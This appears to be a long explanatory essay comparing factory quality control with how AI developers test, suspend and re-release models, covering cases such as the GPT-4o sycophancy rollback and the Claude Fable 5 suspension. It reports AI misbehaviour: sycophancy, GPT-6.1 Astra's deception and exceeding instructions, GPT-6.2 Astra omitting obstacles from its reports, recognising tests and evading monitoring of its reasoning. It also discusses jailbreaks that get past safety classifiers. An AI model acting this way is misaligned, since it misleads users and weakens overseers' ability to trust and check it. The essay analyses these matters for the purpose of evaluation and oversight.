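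Most AI evaluations record only a pass or a fail, but some methods measure a quantity. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying neural networks with a technique that resembles Cpk. It makes many small random changes to an input and each time records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a normal curve to those scores and calculates how often one would cross a danger threshold. They concede that the scores do not always follow the curve, for example, when a language model reads text with typing errors.

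### Drift and design faults

The factory's sampling works as well as it does because it mostly has to catch processes that have drifted out of specification. These tend to stay out, so a modest sample will find them. The bored part's design was sound, but once the tool had worn too far, every hole was too small, and measuring any one of them would have revealed the fault.

Software doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained that a program's faults are present from the start, and the input determines whether one is triggered. A trained model is similar in this respect. If it has a fault, every copy has it, so there are no good copies to separate from the bad.

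Suppose a fault appears in 1 conversation in 100,000. An evaluation of 300 conversations has a 0.3 percent chance of showing it even once, but if the model then handles 100 million conversations, about 1,000 of them will go wrong. An evaluation of this size is quite good at catching a model that has broken down generally, as a worn tool does, but nearly useless against a rare fault that was always there.

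Butler and Finelli were concerned with aircraft, where a typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That implies that one copy of the program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is not enough to estimate a rate.

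Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. For an observer who began with no opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing, after a clean period t₀, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. If we count conversations instead of hours, a model that has completed a million without a failure would have about a 1 percent chance of completing the next 100 million without one.

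Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what testing can establish. In their 2011 sequel, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had inferred such a limit from their earlier work. What testing can feasibly establish depends on the system and the budget, and by 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt had become whether the test set-up and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. This doubt applies even more to AI, because a large developer can generate 3 million test conversations but cannot have people read them all.

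### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The zero-failure rule is valid only if the failure rate stays constant, the tests are a random, independent sample of later use, and the product behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Unlike a bored hole, a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

A model's weights stay as training left them, so in that respect it is steadier than a machine tool, but the system around it and the people using it change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour over several releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also editing system prompts in those periods, so it is unclear how much of the variation came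 from users.

An error limit established on one set of questions may not hold on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state how confident they are and pass a question to someone else when their confidence is too low. The study set the confidence cut-off on one set of questions, aiming for at most 20 percent wrong answers, then applied it to another. All five models exceeded the limit on the second set, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

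Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. Anyone who learns a prompt that turns up once in 100,000 ordinary conversations can use it repeatedly, so a release authority can learn very little about deliberate misuse from the average failure rate. Levy and Perl deliberately leave attackers out of their certificate, following aviation practice, which treats failures as accidents. They also cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after trivial formatting changes.

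Testers can easily lose independence by accident. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 results but no evidence about untested prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure was a count of tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each. Neither number can be used directly as n in the formula, and a "0%" reported without the number of tests can't be used at all.

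Running each prompt only once has the opposite weakness. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 2,128 runs of nine models on tasks where a wrong action could not be undone. No task led to damage on every run. The more capable models did damage on fewer tasks, down from seven in twenty to one. But that one task still led to damage on about half its runs, so a single test had a roughly even chance of clearing the model.

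Developers commonly use a second AI model to judge whether each answer passes, and these judges make mistakes. If a judge catches only 80 percent of failures, 299 answers without a flag rule out only a failure rate of 1.25 percent or higher, instead of 1 percent. The correction is small, but it requires measuring the judge's catch rate against human decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds such a correction into the test, so that an unreliable model does not pass just because the judge is lenient.

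### Repairing and testing again

After repairing a machine, a factory has to make new parts for its validation sample rather than retest the ones that failed, because the repair does not change those parts. For example, after a failed temperature and humidity test, the US military specification *MIL-M-81392(AS)*, reproduced by Integrated Publishing, requires that the first complete lot made with the correction pass.

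An AI developer can run the old prompts again, but a clean result can mislead. Suppose a model fails 3 prompts out of 300, which suggests a failure rate of about 1 percent. The developer trains it until it answers those three properly, and it then passes all 300. By the zero-failure rule, the rate now seems to be below 1 percent. But the training may have fixed only those three prompts, in which case users will see the fault as often as before. To measure how common the fault still is, the developer needs fresh prompts from the same source. The old set is still useful for catching regressions, which are cases that an earlier version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

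Even with fresh prompts, a developer who tests enough versions will eventually get a pass by luck. A model with a 1 percent failure rate has a 5 percent chance of passing 299 new tests. If ten repairs all leave that rate unchanged and each version is tested on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The remedy is to test every version on more prompts. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the minimum sample for L candidates as log(L/δ) / −log(1 − p), where p is the failure rate to be ruled out and δ is the accepted chance of error. With ten candidates and the usual 5 percent chance of error, ruling out a 1 percent failure rate takes 528 clean tests instead of 299. The increase is modest, provided the developer decides on the number of candidates beforehand.

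Testing until the results look good is worse. A tester who needs 59 passes in a row, and restarts the count after each failure, will eventually get them. A system that fails 5 percent of the time would take about 390 tests on average, even if nobody repaired it.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a method that lets testers look at results as they arrive and stop when they like. The method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen limit. The gambler wins money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses money after each session with one. While the chance is still above the limit, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by twenty. If the gambler does reach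 that sum, testers can stop with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below the limit.

Li and colleagues tried this on records of AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. They needed about 3,000 sessions to show that the next one had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a new kind. Under the zero-failure rule, 29 clean tests would be enough for a 10 percent limit, but new kinds kept appearing long after the 29th session. When an AI judge did most of the marking, only about 900 sessions needed a fully reliable verdict, although the total rose to about 9,000.

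Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose engineers removed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the common faults early and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a fault, and nothing limits how much worse a bad repair can make a program. A clean record from before a repair is therefore weaker evidence about the repaired version, and much of the evidence for that version has to come from new testing.

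### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even if a failure is too rare to appear in a test of practical size, it may be possible to estimate how often it will happen. Cpk is used in the same way to estimate how often bad holes will occur from how close the good ones came to the limit.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable measurement for prompts. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply occasionally if someone sends the identical request many times. The fraction of answers that comply is the prompt's elicitation probability. That probability can differ enormously between prompts that all look safe on one try, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values. A bigger deployment receives more of those prompts.

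Jones and colleagues describe a regular pattern in how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under their pattern it shrinks by about the same proportion with every further tenfold increase, from 4 to 2.7 and then to 1.8. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then go wrong about once in 60 tries, although no prompt in the small test came near that rate. In practice, they fit a straight line to transformed values for the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it.

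For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts made from samples of 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk at 90,000 prompts. This is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to certify that the risk is below a given limit. The method depends on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover new uses or attackers who adapt.

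Other researchers make the rare event happen more often and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model and samples answers from it. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a harm rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas the zero-failure rule would need 30,000 clean ones. It goes wrong when the unsafe version rarely gives the harmful answers that the real model would give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to reduce this weakness. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-written answers that seem likely to become harmful, and needs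 no second model.

These techniques mainly estimate the risk from one prompt at a time. Nazeri and colleagues also work on a single prompt, but they add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they have found to get a lower bound on the true risk. A release authority could use this bound to refuse a release but never to grant one, because it puts no upper limit on the risk.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast rate was within two to five times the rate that users later met. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search in 35.2 cases per 100,000,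 compared with a forecast of 1.7. Most of that error came from differences between the test system and the live one, a source of doubt that Littlewood and Strigini had identified in 2011. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

### Prior evidence and staged rollout

All these sample sizes assume that the tester knows nothing except the test results, which critics can fairly say is seldom true. Engineers at the bored-hole plant have changed tools many times and know that a new one cuts to size, so thirty good parts confirm what they already had reason to believe. Developers also know how earlier versions of a model behaved.

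Statisticians can formally add such knowledge with the Bayesian method, which starts from a stated belief and adjusts it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini favour this method, but they warn that it cannot turn a short test into a strong claim. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed that before the test. A developer's good track record doesn't justify so strong a starting belief. Under their formula, if all n of a developer's releases have succeeded, the next has an (n + 1) / (n + 2) chance of succeeding, which is 90 percent after eight releases.

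The previous model's misbehaviour rates can still be an excellent guide to the new model's. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Their forecasts were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, because many rates had hardly changed, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. After a suspension, the old rate is least useful for the behaviour that matters most, which is the one the developer has just tried to change.

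Another way to reduce the number of tests is to require less reliability from the model itself. British nuclear regulators in the early 1990s assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and plants relied on separate safeguards for the rest of the reliability they needed. An AI developer can similarly use a safety classifier to check the model's answers. If the model gave a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 conversations and the classifier missed one in 1,000 of those answers, a harmful answer would reach the user in one conversation in a million. Testing each part to its one-in-1,000 level would take about 3,000 clean tests per part, compared with 3 million to test the whole system to one in a million.

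Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the model and its classifier fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of the same program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. An odd phrasing that confuses a model may well confuse its classifier too, so the developer has to test the two together.

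A staged rollout extends the test into real use. Suppose the developer routes 1 percent of its 100 million conversations to the repaired model. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will cause about 10 failures in that first million, instead of 1,000 in a full release, so the developer will almost certainly have a chance to see one. If a million conversations pass without a failure, the rate is probably below 3 in a million. The sample is also more realistic than any evaluation, but the test works only if someone notices the failures.

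The drawback is that the first users receive output that a factory would still be holding. Philips allows a similar practice, which it calls concurrent or rolling validation, only in special situations. Its example is a part made in such small lots that a full sample takes ten production runs. The supplier may ship each lot before the study ends, but must inspect every critical feature of every part. One failure ends the study and returns the supplier to full inspection until a new study succeeds.

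Ten failures may be acceptable if they reveal a fault that produces wrong sums, but they are far too many if each one helps somebody make a weapon. Waiting for a rollout to reveal that second kind of fault would be too late. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how many failures of each kind are acceptable. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. After repairing a model, a developer would have to meet the same rate again over the same range.

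## AI systems that were withdrawn and released again

A few AI developers have already had to do what the bored-hole plant did: stop a system in use, look for the fault and decide when the system could return to use. Two cases are documented well enough to follow from start to finish. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended a new model, Claude Fable 5, because of a US government order. Three other cases are useful for comparison: Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, the halt to the chatbot Grok's replies in July 2025, and OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

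| Case | Who stopped it | Time in use before the stop | Time until the return | Who allowed the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Four months | About four weeks | The same authority |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Four days | Never, but the older version was back in about a day | OpenAI |
| Grok on X, 2025 | Its developer, xAI | 16 hours | A few days | xAI |
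| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US government | Three days | 19 days | US government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | None | Never, but a successor came out after 50 days | OpenAI |

Most of what outsiders know about the faults and the repairs comes from the companies that built the systems. Journalists can confirm the dates and the official decisions, but they can't rerun the tests. The public cases are also a biased sample, because a company has little reason to report that it fixed a fault nobody complained about.

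### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and many had started to ask it for deeply personal advice.

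OpenAI staff watched the early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The prompt change was containment in the factory sense. It did not change the model's weights or their tendency to produce flattery, but it reduced the number of flattering answers that reached users while staff prepared the rollback.

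OpenAI's update combined separate attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they sometimes favour an answer that agrees with the user.

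Changes that are harmless one at a time can together favor a flattering answer over a candid one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. Now suppose each of three changes moves 10 percentage points of weight from the main signal to the ratings. Any one of them leaves the candid answer ahead, by 7.4 to 6.6. All three together reduce the main signal's weight to 60 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, a reversal that testing each change separately would have missed.

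OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published it only a week after the rollout finished. It did not report retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the flattery went away. The 8D procedure would require a check like that before anyone called the changes the root cause, though retraining a model takes far longer than swapping a boring tool.

### Why the tests passed

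OpenAI checked each new version in several ways before launching it. Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talked to it in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause direct harm. Finally, the company ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one, and compared the two groups' ratings and habits.

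None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The specification set no limit on sycophancy, so the update could pass every test and still be faulty.

Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but the update had just trained the model to produce answers that users would like, so the test was bound to favour it and was not an independent check on the rest. The ratings also came soon after each answer, and users may well approve of encouragement that they regret a month later. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted to relying too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's dealings with ChatGPT develop over time.

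The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good metrics over the testers' vague unease, which it has since described as "the wrong call".

On a Toyota line, a call for help stops the line unless someone clears the problem in time. OpenAI had the opposite default, so the launch would proceed unless the testers' unease was enough to stop it. Whether OpenAI should have stopped the launch is harder to judge than it seems in hindsight, because nobody has published how often expert testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out to be fine. If that happens at most launches, a rule of stopping each time would block nearly all of them.

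OpenAI said that hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems would become "launch-blocking", so any of them could hold up a release. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It promised to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even minor updates, since it had expected the withdrawn update to be too subtle to mention. These changes filled the gap in the specification, but OpenAI set no numerical limit and named no one outside the launch process who could insist on a hold.

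### Rollback before diagnosis

Rollback gave OpenAI an advantage that few factories have. The bored-hole plant can't undo the wear on a tool. It must at least find the worn tool before it can make another good part, and it loses 60 parts of production for every hour it spends looking. OpenAI still had the earlier weights, unchanged, so it could restore the service while it was still testing fixes and publish its fuller explanation about three days after the rollback ended.

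A rollback relieves the pressure on whoever controls the hold. In a factory, a production manager wants a stopped cell running again and may press the quality engineer to accept the first plausible cause. After a rollback, customers have a working product, so the faulty version can stay on hold for as long as the investigation takes. But the investigation may lose its urgency once the complaints stop. OpenAI had no restart test to report for the withdrawn GPT-4o update because it had restored the old version instead of releasing a repaired one.

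A developer can also define the suspect window more exactly than a factory can. The inspector in the plant had to gauge parts one by one to find where the fault began. A developer that records which version produced each answer can tell which answers are suspect, even if the new version reached some users a day before others. But it can't quarantine them. Nexteer's suppliers have to find suspect parts in warehouses and on trucks, whereas an answer has had its effect as soon as someone reads it and acts on it. OpenAI doesn't mention, in either of its two accounts, going back to people whom the update had encouraged to do something rash.

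The old version doesn't need a fresh validation sample because it already has a record in use. That is reasonable after a few days, but the record becomes less useful over time as users find new purposes for the model and attackers find new ways around its safeguards. The old version may also have a milder form of the same fault, and OpenAI's earlier discussions of sycophancy were about GPT-4o itself. Users also lose whatever the update had improved, such as its fresher data. If every version has the fault, there is no sound version to restore.

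### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so it had much stronger safeguards, including safety classifiers. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

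Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it issued an export control order on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using both models, with immediate effect. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

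Officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government therefore imposed this stop against the company's wishes. It was also cruder than a line stop, because a rule about foreigners removed a general-purpose product from Americans as well. The order covered only the two new models, so customers could fall back on older ones. For users of a coding assistant, switching to an older model is usually an inconvenience, but the order would be worse for a business that had built something only the new model could run.

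Anthropic objected that the fault did not justify a suspension. It reported that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration code. In its view, the jailbreak had only reached routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a slightly successful attack would still unlock only harmless requests.

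If the tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 denied an attacker nothing in this case. That objection doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because a jailbreak is evidence about the safeguards, and Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure that the method would work only on easy tasks. A factory faces the same uncertainty when one part from a new machine is slightly out of specification, and it stops the machine without waiting to learn whether the part would have failed. But the factory has a written limit that the part exceeded. No such limit existed for Fable 5, so the two sides were still arguing about whether there was a defect when the product was already off the market.

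### The repair and its test

Anthropic trained a better classifier, aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, rather than retraining the model. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban* noted that the underlying model was essentially the same when it returned. This resembles adding an inspection station at the end of a production line and leaving the machine unchanged. Inspection can be a good solution if the station is reliable, and this fix took less than three weeks. It may even be the right approach here, because defenders want the model to be able to find vulnerabilities, and the fault was in who could use that ability.

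According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the company did not give the number of attempts behind the figure. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic said the information in the few cases that got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reviews users' past activity for patterns of misuse, which might reveal repeated attempts.

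The figure also covers only one known technique. Testing a sample of the fault that staff have just repaired shows that the repair worked, but it provides much less evidence about methods nobody has reported. Anthropic acknowledged that probably no model will ever be completely immune to jailbreaks. At the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to submit what they found. It did not report searching the conversations from 9 to 12 June for other people who had used the known technique, which would have been the equivalent of sorting the 120 suspect parts.

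The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. In the case of GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI checked anything before the rollback. But the public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, which said that the researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this was true of the old ones, it is hard to see how the same finding could justify lifting a hold that those safeguards had prompted, since a validation sample is supposed to give different results before and after the repair.

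Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Because real attacks are rare, even a small rise can affect many people. If one coding request in 100,000 used the reported technique, and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 1 percent of the others, it would interrupt about 1,000 more harmless requests for every real attempt. Users whose requests are flagged still get an answer, but from Opus 4.8, a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that within days of the return some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted.

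A plant expects to relax its extra inspections once the readings are steady, and Anthropic promised to refine the new classifier in the same way. It has since refined a different classifier, the one for biology requests. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which Anthropic preferred to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules behind that classifier, retrained it and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally" catch harmful requests but published no miss rate, so the public can't tell how much protection was lost, if any.

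### Lifting a hold without a standard

The government lifted the hold in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Bove put at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, with the large cloud services to follow. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model. This has no real counterpart in the bored-hole plant, where an undersized hole is a defect for every customer.

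The Commerce Department had authority over the release. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by GovConWire, a trade news site for government contractors. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick had mentioned "significant progress" in the talks and the company's commitment to work on protocols and standards for security assessments. On the day the controls were lifted, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

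Some of this has little to do with whether Fable 5 was fit to return. In the Daihatsu case, Japan's transport ministry treated the safety of the cars and the conduct of the company as separate questions. In Washington, one negotiation covered both, though no test of Fable 5 could show whether Anthropic would keep its promises about later models. Anthropic also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to the jailbreak. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that the risk of the government switching off its models again could hinder the sale.

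The most common criticism was that nobody had set the conditions for releasing a suspended model beforehand. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the lack of a set process for government approval the biggest lesson of the affair. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argued that companies need to know what standards they must meet, and doubted whether governments should intervene in releases at all. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the same complaint, but it admitted that developers were no better prepared, since they had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

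The critics are right about the lack of a standard. Without one, Anthropic could not work towards a known target, and the public can't tell whether the government released Fable 5 because it was safe enough or because the talks had gone well. An emergency stop can be justified without a finished standard, since there may be no time to write one. But the 18 days between the order and the lifting of the controls were long enough to publish at least a provisional list of conditions.

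### ChatGPT in Italy and Grok on X

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Garante objected that the company had no clear legal basis for training on people's data, did not tell them about it and did not check users' ages. About two weeks later, the Garante published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI put up clearer notices, let people object to the use of their data for training and asked users to confirm their age. It restored access to ChatGPT on 28 April but still had to add a proper age-verification system.

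The restart was orderly because an official could check whether each of the Garante's conditions had been met. The conditions concerned the service around the model, and OpenAI did not change the model itself. On one point that did involve the model, the company said that it was not yet technically possible to correct false statements about a person, and offered to erase the information instead. The Garante still let the service return. Written conditions work best for things a company can change by writing a notice or a form. It would be much harder to write a condition of this kind for a learned behaviour such as flattery.

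Elon Musk's company xAI concluded that the fault in its chatbot Grok was also outside the model's weights. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI removed posts and switched off Grok's written replies the same day. Four days later xAI said that a software change, live for 16 hours, had given Grok some old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Staff had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. They deleted those lines, and the replies resumed.

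This search for a cause was better than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because removing an instruction and running the model again takes minutes. Containment was less successful. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" during the episode, and the name spread across the internet. When users asked Grok 4, a newer version released on 9 July, for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and sometimes gave that name, so the earlier version's bad output affected the newer version's answers.

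In both of these cases, the people responsible could identify the cause and remove it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the company resumed internal security tests in July 2026 after repairing the visible fault, and the deeper problem returned within days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, held before release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). One expected selling point was its ability to handle tasks with less human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1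 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Working with less supervision would also have given it more chances to exceed its instructions.

This is the case most like a factory's final inspection. The suspect window is empty because no customer had the model, and users kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In May 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as launch-blocking, and it seems to have kept that promise here even though it had planned a release date. However, a company can still use a model internally while holding its release. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, and its staff did use the next version before customers got it.

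Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision, but several wanted more information. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

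Independent oversight would not be enough without a standard. The Fable 5 suspension had an outside authority but no published criteria. With Astra, OpenAI evidently had some criteria, but it set them itself, tested the model against them, decided the result, and could change them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, it was also rewriting the document that defines that threshold. OpenAI had a fair reason to revise it, since most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Still, a factory that revised its drawings while doubtful parts were in the cage would have to work hard to convince its customers.

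GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the hold. Some of what OpenAI did before that release is public. It adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, because tests had shown the models becoming easier to jailbreak. It also strengthened its internal security and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI determined that the new model did reach the critical threshold for hacking, so the case for release depended on the safeguards.

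OpenAI's response to the deception and the overstepping is much less clear. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the company's safety report, lists the report's main findings. They compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model customers had received, and none compares it with the model OpenAI had withheld. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a problem the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses under the heading "Blocker Deception".

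A reader can infer that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI released one and not the other. These findings don't show how large the improvement was, or whether it came from retraining, new safeguards or a different judgement of the same behaviour. Seeing the withheld model's scores beside the new ones would help a great deal. Samsung's customers, by contrast, learned which battery fault the company had found and which supplier's cells had it.

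Another weakness of comparing each model with the last one released is that it allows a series of small declines, each acceptable next to the one before, just as a gauge that wears down can pass smaller and smaller holes. Mowshowitz, who thought that GPT-6 Astra already seemed misaligned, argues that even similar scores mean losing ground, because the tests are likely to become more misleading over time and the challenge harder. That may be too harsh on a model with stronger safeguards around it. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning, so an equal score is weaker evidence than it was for the earlier model.

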